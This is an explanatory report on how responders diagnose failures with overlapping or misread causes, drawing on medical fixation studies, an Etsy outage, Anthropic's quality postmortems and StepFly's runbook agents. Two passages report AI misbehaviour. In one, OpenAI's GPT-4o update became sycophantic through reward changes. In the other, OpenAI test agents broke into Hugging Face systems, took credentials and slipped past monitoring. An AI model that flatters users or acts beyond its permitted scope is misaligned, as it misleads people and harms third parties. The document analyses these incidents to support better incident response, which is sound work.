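Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to explain the patterns. The simulated doctor's leading diagnosis starts with a plausibility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctor takes treatment steps, which gradually produce evidence for or against it. Meanwhile, an alternative becomes more plausible as the patient fails to recover. If the alternative overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and begins a new series of steps.

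The more plausible a doctor finds the leading diagnosis, the less weight they give to new evidence, which creates a feedback loop. A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a responder has a confidence of 0.5 in an explanation and sees a reading that alone would justify only 0.2. They mix this with what they expected to see, which would justify 1. If the expectation's share of the mixture equals their confidence, their new confidence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is higher than before even though the reading was evidence against the explanation.

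A second responder gives the expectation half as much weight. The result is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so confidence falls. If both responders move their confidence halfway to the new value after each reading, three such readings raise the first responder's confidence from 0.5 to 0.64 and lower the second's to 0.39.

In the researchers' main simulations, the first three diagnoses the doctor considers are wrong and the fourth is right. With a strong feedback loop, the doctor never leaves the first diagnosis. With a weak loop, the doctor quickly drops the three wrong diagnoses, then drops the right one before the treatment steps have produced enough evidence to support it. With a moderate loop, the doctor keeps each diagnosis long enough to test it and settles on the fourth.

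Jumping between explanations fails because gathering evidence takes time. Some treatment steps also work as tests. For example, if a doctor can pass something down the breathing tube, a blockage is less likely. A doctor who thinks of a blockage but moves on without checking has learned nothing about whether there is one. Some confidence in an unproven explanation is useful because it keeps the responder working on it until the results come in.

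How quickly responders act also affects whether they keep the correct explanation. The researchers ran the weak-loop version 11 times, varying how long treatment steps took from 1 to 16 minutes. When the doctor acted quickly, the evidence arrived in time for the doctor to keep the correct diagnosis, but when the doctor acted slowly, an alternative overtook it first. Similarly, if a rollback takes 20 minutes to reach every server, a team that gives up on the rollback after 10 minutes has not tested its explanation.

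The researchers warn that training people to avoid fixation may make them more likely to jump between diagnoses. They expect this particularly when the situation is urgent, many explanations are plausible, information is slow to arrive and the responders are inexperienced. Many AI service incidents would fit that description.

The model shows that these mechanisms could produce the four patterns, but not that they did in the 39 doctors. The researchers chose the model's settings partly by comparing its output with those doctors' behaviour. They acknowledge that they have too little data and that other models could fit it. For example, a simulated doctor can also become fixated because new ideas come too slowly.

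Compound failures are harder to learn from than the blocked tube was. In the main simulations, evidence supports a correct diagnosis and counts against a wrong one. But when two faults are active, repairing one may bring a partial recovery, which can look like evidence of a single fault. An action can also change the problem, as opening the valve did in the heart operation.

Acting in order to learn is also risky if the action is hard to undo. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers considered closing a valve on a second fuel cell. They had already closed one on another cell, so the spacecraft would permanently lose two-thirds of the power supply in its main section. *Behind Human Error* recounts how the flight director, Glynn Lunney, kept asking whether the oxygen pressure might be levelling off, and had a controller consult his support team again. Lunney agreed to close the valve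 only when they saw no other choice. The explosion had already closed it, but he had no way of knowing.

### The surgical checklist trial

Written checklists can help people carry out more of the right steps in a crisis. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013) tested this with operating-room teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals. An individual doctor may rarely see a crisis such as cardiac arrest, even though such crises are common across a large hospital.

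HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises* describes a study of 17 teams and 106 simulated crises. The researchers randomly assigned each team to handle half its crises with a set of checklists and half from memory. Because every team worked under both conditions, a difference in skill between teams is unlikely to explain the result.

Teams using checklists failed to follow life-saving steps 75 percent less often, 2 Minute Medicine reports. Of the participants, 97 percent said they would want a team to use the checklist if they were the patient. Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) notes that because the crises were simulated, the trial does not show whether teams would follow the steps as well with real patients.

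The trial provides less evidence about crises that a team misrecognises. NEJM Clinician lists several scenarios that each had one main problem, including a severe allergic reaction and air in the bloodstream. In two others, one problem followed another. In one, heavy bleeding led to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that pumps almost no blood. In the other, low blood pressure came before a dangerously slow or fast heartbeat. Because the second problem came later and had its own distinctive sign, these cases are easier to untangle than two unrelated faults whose symptoms mix from the start.

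The study mainly measured how many of the recommended steps teams carried out, not how accurately they diagnosed the crisis. A team that opened the wrong checklist would presumably have missed many of the steps it needed, so this mistake cannot have been common enough to cancel out the overall benefit. It could be much more common in a misleading failure, where a team might follow every step of the wrong checklist and become more convinced of the wrong explanation because its work was progressing in an orderly way.

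### Engineers at Etsy

Software engineers also have to form explanations while trying to limit the damage. In the thesis *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) studied a team that handled an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, during the busy holiday season. A 2020 article on the thesis, also called *Trade-offs under pressure*, gives a timeline of the incident, which happened on 4 December 2014.

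At 1:06 p.m., people began to report that Etsy's homepage was showing generic trending items instead of personal recommendations. Twelve minutes later, the engineers saw that a request supplying the homepage's sidebar had become much slower. By 1:24, they were asking whether a "featured shop" in the sidebar was responsible. They traced the errors to requests for a single shop, which had closed. At 1:36, they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to this shop, and they began to suspect the part of the sidebar that showed blog posts instead.

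The team took down the post, and by about 2:15 they had restored the sidebar without its blog section. Etsy's system normally cached the sidebar's data, but it did not cache the error it received for the closed shop, so it repeated the full request every time someone loaded the page.

The "featured shop" explanation was close to the truth, since a shop was involved, and the engineers could easily have stayed with it. They gave it up when more specific evidence pointed to the blog. They raised five explanations during the incident and looked for evidence that might confirm or refute each one. After each repair, they checked whether it had worked.

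Allspaw identified three rules of thumb that the engineers used for diagnosis. They first looked for a recent software change that might explain the problem. If they found none, they widened the search to anything that might have contributed. Among the possible explanations, they chose the one that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or an older one that had been hard to diagnose. This last rule saves time when an old fault returns, but it could also lead responders to the wrong explanation when a different fault produces similar symptoms.

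The fourth rule was about coordination. The engineers relied more on review by colleagues than on automated tests when they changed the software. They twice released a change before the tests had finished. A colleague can judge whether a repair makes sense, which an automated test may not be able to do. But a colleague who has followed the discussion from the start may share its mistaken assumption.

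Allspaw had good evidence of what the eight engineers did: their chat messages, records of the graphs they opened, the times of their changes, and interviews in which he used records to prompt their memories. But he studied only one outage, and the response to it succeeded, so the study shows that engineers can abandon a plausible explanation within minutes but doesn't show how often they fail to.

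### Evidence on the remedies

Of three common remedies for fixation, bringing in a fresh observer has the most direct support. *Behind Human Error* cites data on successful and failed attempts to correct mistaken explanations, which show that teams usually need someone with a fresh point of view to make the correction. In the three nuclear crews that recovered from an implausible explanation, the better one also came from a different crew member.

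All of this evidence is observational, with no comparison group of similar teams that got no fresh observer. Newcomers may also seem more perceptive only because more evidence is available by the time they arrive. They may also adopt the team's explanation if they hear it first. One precaution is to give newcomers the readings and the actions taken so far, and ask for their explanation before telling them the team's.

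*Behind Human Error* suggests related approaches, such as having some team members develop explanations separately or assigning one person to criticise the leading explanation. It also proposes displays that show more clearly whether the system is meeting its goals. The book says only that these remedies may work "in principle", a weaker claim than its report about fresh observers.

There is less support for having responders list alternatives aloud. Rudolph counted the diagnoses doctors considered, partly from what they said aloud, and in the group with the highest average, all 17 doctors failed to solve the breathing problem. The 11 fixated doctors also considered several alternatives but stayed with their favourite. This suggests that naming alternatives is not enough, although it is not a controlled test of the remedy, because nobody told the doctors to make a list or reminded them of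 it later. The Etsy engineers searched for evidence on each explanation they discussed, so a more promising version of the list would include, for each item, a test that could distinguish it from the others.

Psychologists can induce fixation with puzzles whose obvious solution does not work, then compare ways of overcoming it. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) describes such experiments and considers what they might mean for anaesthesia. Puzzles make it easier to isolate what helps, but they lack a deteriorating patient and a team whose actions change the problem. A technique that helps with a puzzle would still need testing in a realistic emergency.

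The evidence is less direct for timed reviews, in which the team stops at set intervals to reconsider its explanation. People tend not to notice their own fixation, so it makes sense for a clock or a colleague to prompt the review. But the fixated doctors had already considered their favourite diagnosis ten times on average, so a team could easily use a review to go over the same explanation again. Morrison and colleagues' model also suggests that timing matters, because a team that reconsiders before a test has produced a result may reject the right explanation.

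A review is more likely to help if the team decides in advance when a result is due and what would count against its explanation. The nuclear crew that delayed safety injection did something similar by agreeing to start it if they could not maintain the water level. Before a rollback, an AI team could agree to test the document index if wrong answers have not fallen by half within 20 minutes of the rollback reaching every server.

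## AI incidents with overlapping or misread causes

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. The complaints looked at first like normal variation in user feedback. By late August they were more frequent and persistent, so the company opened an investigation and eventually found three separate faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives enough detail to check how a common runbook rule would have worked.

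### Three faults in August 2025

The first error was in routing, the step that sends each request to a server. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, the system mistakenly sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, and the answers to them were worse. The error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

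On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 times the original share. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server while the fault lasted.

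Users had very different experiences because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up questions too, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

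Meanwhile, on 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, AI chips made by Google. The models on these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back.

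The last fault was in sampling, the step that picks the next token. A model calculates a probability for every possible token and then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, the sampling code keeps only the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. In December 2024, engineers discovered that the code for TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 97 percent after "The capital of France is" and the code drops "Paris", the next word has to come from those that share the other 3 percent.

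The December problem appeared when the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was zero. Engineers added a workaround for that case and later traced the problem to rounding. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two parts of the calculation could therefore rank different tokens as most likely. In late August (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

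But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the sampling code used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely ones. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chip processes together), the bug made this method return completely wrong results. The engineers had diagnosed the December problem correctly, but their fix exposed a different fault, as opening the closed valve did in the heart operation.

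The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back that model's sampling code on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and rolled back its code too on 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back its code as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use.

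Customers learned about the faults in stages. The first update in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of status notices, appeared on 9 September and listed two resolved faults, the routing error and one that had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, and its postmortem described all three faults on 17 September. The engineers evidently knew about the corrupted output by 2 September, when they rolled back the change that caused it. But a company running its own chatbot on Claude and relying on the first notice would have had no explanation for the stray Thai words.

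Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the faults. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the combined complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

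### Undoing the latest change

Suppose a responder had followed the runbook rule "undo the latest change", starting on 31 August and repeating it as long as complaints continued. The table shows the results of applying this rule to Sonnet 4, the only model that all three faults may have affected. These results are inferences from Anthropic's dates and percentages.

| Change undone | What this would probably have fixed | What would have remained |
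|---|---|---|
| Load balancing, 29 August | Most of the misrouting, which would fall back to about 0.8 percent of requests | The routing error, the corrupted output and any sampling errors |
| New sampling code, 25 or 26 August | Any sampling errors, because the old workaround would return | The routing error, the corrupted output and a hidden compiler bug |
| TPU configuration, 25 August | The corrupted output | The routing error and the hidden compiler bug |
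| The change behind the routing error, 5 August | The remaining misrouting | The hidden compiler bug |

Undoing the load-balancing change would have been worthwhile, since it could have cut misrouting by up to 95 percent from its peak. It would also have been the most misleading step, because complaints would have dropped sharply, giving the team good reason to record load balancing as the cause. The load-balancing change did harm only because the routing error already existed. Anthropic corrected the routing logic instead, which made the change safe to keep.

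Removing all the symptoms would have taken four rollbacks, the last undoing a change almost four weeks old. In practice it would probably have taken more. Anthropic names only the changes that mattered, but a company that runs several models on three kinds of hardware must have made others in the same weeks, and responders would have had to undo those too or find a reason to skip them.

The rule works better when applied to one model at a time. Haiku 3.5 had only the sampling fault, so an engineer who examined only that model and the changes that affected it could have found the cause with one rollback. Undoing the latest change to the whole service would have reversed the load balancing change without improving Haiku. Sonnet 4 would still have had a compound failure, because the misrouting and the corrupted output were both active from 25 August to 2 September.

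The rule also helps only once someone has a reason to use it. On 5 August it might have led investigators straight to the routing error, but so few requests were affected that the complaints did not stand out.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code users noticed another decline in quality the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. It reported that this time the model itself and the API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model, were working normally.

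| Change | Active | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning repeatedly deleted from some sessions (the cache fault) | 26 March to 10 April | Claude was forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code |

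The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* refers to "three overlapping product changes". By Anthropic's dates, only the lower effort and the cache fault overlapped, for 12 days from 26 March. The instruction to keep answers short arrived six days after the cache fault ended. On 13 April, none of the three changes should have been affecting an up-to-date copy of Claude Code, so a complaint from that day needs another explanation, such as the user not having installed the repaired version yet.

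Anthropic lowered the effort deliberately because, at high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort on 7 April and now calls the original decision the wrong trade-off.

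The cache fault was still active for three more days. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026), a news item from 7 April, reported that the official response had blamed the lower default, but that users still had the problem after raising the effort themselves. When two faults overlap and responders have accounted for only one, some symptoms are likely to persist like this. However, the item is a brief second-hand report and cannot show that these users were experiencing the cache fault.

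Boris Cherny, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News), found similar evidence when he read the transcripts of five sessions that a user had submitted. Every request had run at high effort, so the lower default could not explain the problem in those sessions. Reading the transcripts was a good way to tell possible causes apart because it was quick, changed nothing and ruled out a cause that the company already accepted as real.

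Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model adjust how much it reasons on each turn. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so it is unclear whether engineers later rejected this explanation or found a cause that the published list omits.

### The cache fault

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches the processed conversation, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the system removes the conversation from the cache and has to process it again in full when the user returns. InfoQ relays an example from Cherny in which a user with 900,000 tokens of conversation comes back after an hour and uses a significant part of their allowance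 on one message.

To reduce this cost, engineers changed the program to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current step. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions.

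The same bug probably explains why some users reported that their usage limits were running out too quickly, a complaint that seemed unrelated to memory. The change was meant to reduce usage, but each deletion altered the conversation so that it no longer matched the cache, and the system had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this extra processing led to the complaints, although it gives no figures.

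A support team could easily have treated these complaints as two faults, sending reports of forgetfulness to the people who maintain the model and reports about limits to the people who handle billing. Neither group would have had a reason to look at idle sessions. It would have been simple to check whether both problems began in the same sessions, after a break of more than an hour.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. An engineer who repeated a customer's task in a new session would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic was also running an internal experiment on how the system queues messages, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty change had already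 passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

During the investigation, engineers found the harmful instruction more systematically, by removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did and using a broader set of tests. The instruction had told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no loss of quality, but one of the broader tests showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction did its harm in combination with other prompt changes.

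InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found the instruction still in the prompt after Anthropic said it was gone. The user wrote a program to counteract it and got better results, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. However, this is one person's account, and the program also countered other habits, such as failing to reread source material. Responders can check whether an instruction remains after a rollback by reading the prompt that a live session receives.

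### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic wrote both postmortems and holds the server records that could confirm or contradict them. It also has a commercial interest in being believed when it says in both that it never reduces quality on purpose. For the 2026 incident, there is independent evidence that something was wrong. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely felt drop in performance and weeks of user protests.

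Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, published the most detailed outside evidence, an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Wallstreetcn, she found that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by 67 percent and that Claude read files before editing them 70 percent less often. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's postmortem does not verify every claim.

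However, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a version of the analysis posted by benvanik, ties the decline to a different cause, a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. It describes quality as starting to slide that month, while the earliest change on Anthropic's list dates from 4 March. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, replied that the February change affected only what users saw, not the reasoning itself.

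The logs are good evidence of a decline but weaker evidence of its cause. Two changes in the same month may be unrelated, as with the shop's cache and its model rollback. The comparison with January is also weak, because Claude had deleted most of that month's raw logs and only a summary survived. Claude also produced the analysis. If the February change removed reasoning from the log files as well as from the screen, some of the apparent fall in reasoning could be due to missing data. That would not explain why Claude read fewer files, though, so there could still have been another fault before 4 March.

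### Changes that may do harm only together

At Anthropic, the routing error and the cache fault would each have been harmful alone. Changes may also cause harm through their combination, as OpenAI suggested after it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have tipped the model into this behaviour.

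The changes included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

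As a hypothetical example, suppose a flattering answer scores five points less than an honest one on the main signal, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer two extra points. The honest answer still leads by three points with any one change and by one point with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by one. An engineer who tested each change separately would have approved all three.

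Finding the cause afterwards would be just as awkward. Removing any one of the three changes would let the honest answer win again, so whichever change the engineer removed first would look like the only cause. A better test would also try the suspected change alone. In the example, it would do no harm, which shows that the failure also requires the other two changes.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The test results looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to release the model anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

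OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Rolling back the latest update worked well here because it contained all the suspect changes, so responders could remove them without knowing how they interacted. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of the repair. The company does not report retraining the model with only some of the changes to test their effects.

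### What collections of incidents show

Individual postmortems cannot show how common compound failures are, because companies choose which incidents to write about. Larger collections of incidents help answer part of that question.

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. All occurred in systems that combine several AI components, such as a document search, a model and a set of tools. "Compound" here describes the systems, not the number of faults. Each incident had to have a documented root cause and to have either affected users or led to an on-call engineer being called in.

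In 51 percent of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed all its health checks. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The delay makes it harder to tell which change to undo. A team that makes two changes a day would have about eight to consider by the time it noticed an average silent failure, and more than one of them might be harmful.

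One company had a job that regularly rebuilt its document index. The index stores each document as an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the search compares these with an embedding of the customer's question. The job switched to a new embedding model for the documents while the system still used the old one for questions. The average similarity between questions and the documents found for them fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. The company found out nine days later, after a user complained.

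Someone investigating that complaint would probably have started with the model, since it wrote the wrong answer. Paul and Nandy report that faults in document search often lead to errors in the generated text. They recommend checks between components, and their experiments used one that required an average similarity above 0.62. A check with that threshold would have caught this failure at once, but other systems would need their own thresholds.

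Paul and Nandy also looked for three patterns that occur across different kinds of failure: silent degradation, a fault that grows as it spreads from one component to the next, and output with the right format but the wrong meaning. They found at least two of these patterns in 11 percent of incidents. That figure does not measure how often compound failures occur, because a single fault can produce two patterns. The outdated question embeddings, for instance, caused a silent failure that also spread from the search to the model. The researchers assigned each incident to the component boundary where it began, so their classification could not record two independent faults in one incident.

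Paul and Nandy then deliberately caused 23 faults in a test system, one for each type of failure in their classification, and tested several protective measures. Based on their results, teams with at least three of these measures would recover in an average of 8.4 minutes instead of 28.7. Each scenario had only one fault, so the figures do not show how well the measures work when faults overlap. They also acknowledge that they compared the measures with basic monitoring alone, without the automatic retries that many companies already use.

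The work appeared at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. According to the paper, no single measure addresses more than 40 percent of failure types. In their slides, Paul and Nandy instead say that no single measure shortens recovery by more than 40 percent. The published results do not show which claim is right.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* covers far more incidents, using Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for other cloud services. False alarms made up 11 percent of the generative AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 3.8 percent for other cloud services. Almost half the AI services were still in development or preview at the time, so mature services may now do better.

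In the severe incidents, strange output could come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a code bug or a customer's misuse. The stray Thai words in Anthropic's incident came from a wrong setting, but an engineer at Microsoft who had seen worn-out chips produce gibberish might have replaced the hardware first.

Rollbacks resolved 15.2 percent of these severe incidents. Another 19.7 percent ended without any specific repair, for example because the system retried a failed operation until it worked. Such an incident could end just after an unrelated rollback, as the shop's complaints did.

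Microsoft's engineers also resolved incidents faster when they had a runbook. The runbooks may explain part of the difference, but teams are more likely to have written them for familiar problems, which are easier to solve even without one. Monitors often attach a link to the right runbook, and the incidents they detect tend to have clearer symptoms than those customers report.

The Microsoft study cannot show how often compound failures occur either. When an incident had several symptoms or could fit several categories, the researchers chose the most prominent one. This is reasonable for finding out what usually goes wrong, but it means that an incident with two causes is recorded under only one.

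### The Hugging Face breach

Responders can also understand what is happening to their system but be mistaken about where it comes from. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Language models that sort the company's security alerts had picked out several signals that together pointed to a break-in.

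The responders had to examine a record of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the days it estimates this would normally have taken.

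From these records, Hugging Face correctly concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the intrusion. It did not know which model they used, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open model without restrictions. It wrote of an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. The agents actually belonged to OpenAI and were taking a cybersecurity test, which neither suggestion covered.

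This failure was misleading because the evidence matched an ordinary criminal break-in carried out with new tools. Only the intruder's reported targets did not fit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays an interview in which Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, said the intruder had been looking at cybersecurity datasets and not at anything a human attacker could sell. He said this after the source was known, so it is unclear how much weight the responders could have given this detail at the time.

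Hugging Face could protect its platform without knowing the source of the intrusion. It closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These steps would have been right whether the source was a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway test. Being wrong about the source mattered for other decisions, such as whom to notify and how to stop the agents, since only OpenAI could stop them where they were running.

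OpenAI had received its own warnings but had not connected them with a break-in elsewhere. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity during the test on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff investigated and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

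The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that a security tool then flagged unusual activity involving accounts and permissions in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, and that staff linked the activity to the cybersecurity test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

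While investigating the alert, OpenAI's responders found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials in files recovered from an account on another company's storage service. When contacted, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the two companies might have been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

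Each match made coincidence less likely. Credentials can leak to several people, so that match alone could have meant that two unrelated intruders had obtained them. It is much harder to explain why Hugging Face's records would also contain an OpenAI server name and the account that OpenAI had just searched. Neither company could have made this comparison alone, because each had only its own records.

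OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and about ten days after the intrusion began. The companies' first accounts still differed on how the agents had got in, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its report to law enforcement.

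The identification of OpenAI's agents is better supported than most single-company accounts because it rests on matching records from two organisations, one of which was the victim. At OpenAI's request, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed the agents' activity, but only from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The account of what OpenAI's staff knew before and after those dates therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

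## AI agents that carry out runbooks

Hugging Face's responders used a language model to work through the records of an intrusion, while people directed the response. Some companies now also have AI agents follow runbooks. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools such as a log search. When an alert arrives, the agent opens a runbook, carries out the checks and reports a diagnosis. Some agents then attempt the repair.

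*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does the diagnostic part of this work at Microsoft. The company's written guides were not ready for automation. The researchers studied 92 troubleshooting guides from nine teams, most of them 5 to 15 steps long, and pairs of reviewers read each one line by line. Unclear instructions, such as a step that did not describe the action or a condition that nobody could measure, made up 37 percent of the problems they found. Another 27 percent concerned database queries, often because the writer had left in the time range of an old incident. In a further 20 percent, the guide omitted a piece of data or did not explain where it came from.

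### How an agent follows a runbook

Before any incident, StepFly uses a language model to convert the written guide into a flow chart, in which each step leads to others under stated conditions. The guide's authors check the result. The model also turns the guide's database queries into small programs, so the agent later only has to supply details such as the start time. The queries average 27 lines, and agents that wrote them from scratch during an incident often made mistakes.

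During an incident, a scheduler finds the guide and assigns its first step to an executor, a language model that may work only on that step. The executor runs a query or calculation and decides which condition the result meets. The scheduler then starts the step that this condition leads to.

Mao and colleagues use the example of a guide for drops in availability, the share of requests that a service handles successfully:

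1. Find the most common error in the service's logs.
2. If it is a known issue, stop.
3. Otherwise, look for a recent release. If the error comes from a file that the release changed, recommend a rollback.
4. Otherwise, compare the service's availability with that of an upstream service it depends on. If the two are strongly correlated, transfer the incident to the upstream team.
5. Otherwise, ask an engineer to investigate.

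A compound failure could mislead an agent at every stage of this work, starting with the choice of runbook. If a database fault and a bad release overlap and the database alert arrives first, the agent will open the database runbook, which may not mention releases.

The flow chart has no path back to an earlier step, so the agent can't get stuck in the kind of endless loop that trapped one nuclear crew between two procedures. But the agent also can't return to a check when a new symptom appears. In one of the simulated leaks, most crews had passed the relevant check before the radiation appeared.

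The first query returns only the most common error. If one fault causes 600 errors a minute and another causes 400, the agent will investigate the first and may never look at the second.

The agent may also misinterpret the correlation in step 4, which measures whether two readings move together but not whether one is large enough to account for the other. Suppose the upstream service's availability falls from 100 to 98 to 96 percent, while that of the agent's own service falls from 100 to 94 to 88. The correlation is perfect, but if each upstream failure causes one failed request, the upstream fault explains only about 4 of the 12 lost points. A second fault, growing in proportion to the first, must explain the other 8.

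Mao and colleagues also made a faster version of this guide, in which the agent checks for known issues, recent releases and upstream faults at the same time and stops as soon as one check succeeds. In several real incidents, the agent found a strong upstream correlation while it was still examining releases, so the researchers could end that examination early. This usually saves time, because about 73 percent of the incidents handled with this guide came from a service that the affected service depended on. But in a compound failure, the agent would abandon the check that could have found the second fault.

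### What StepFly's success rate measures

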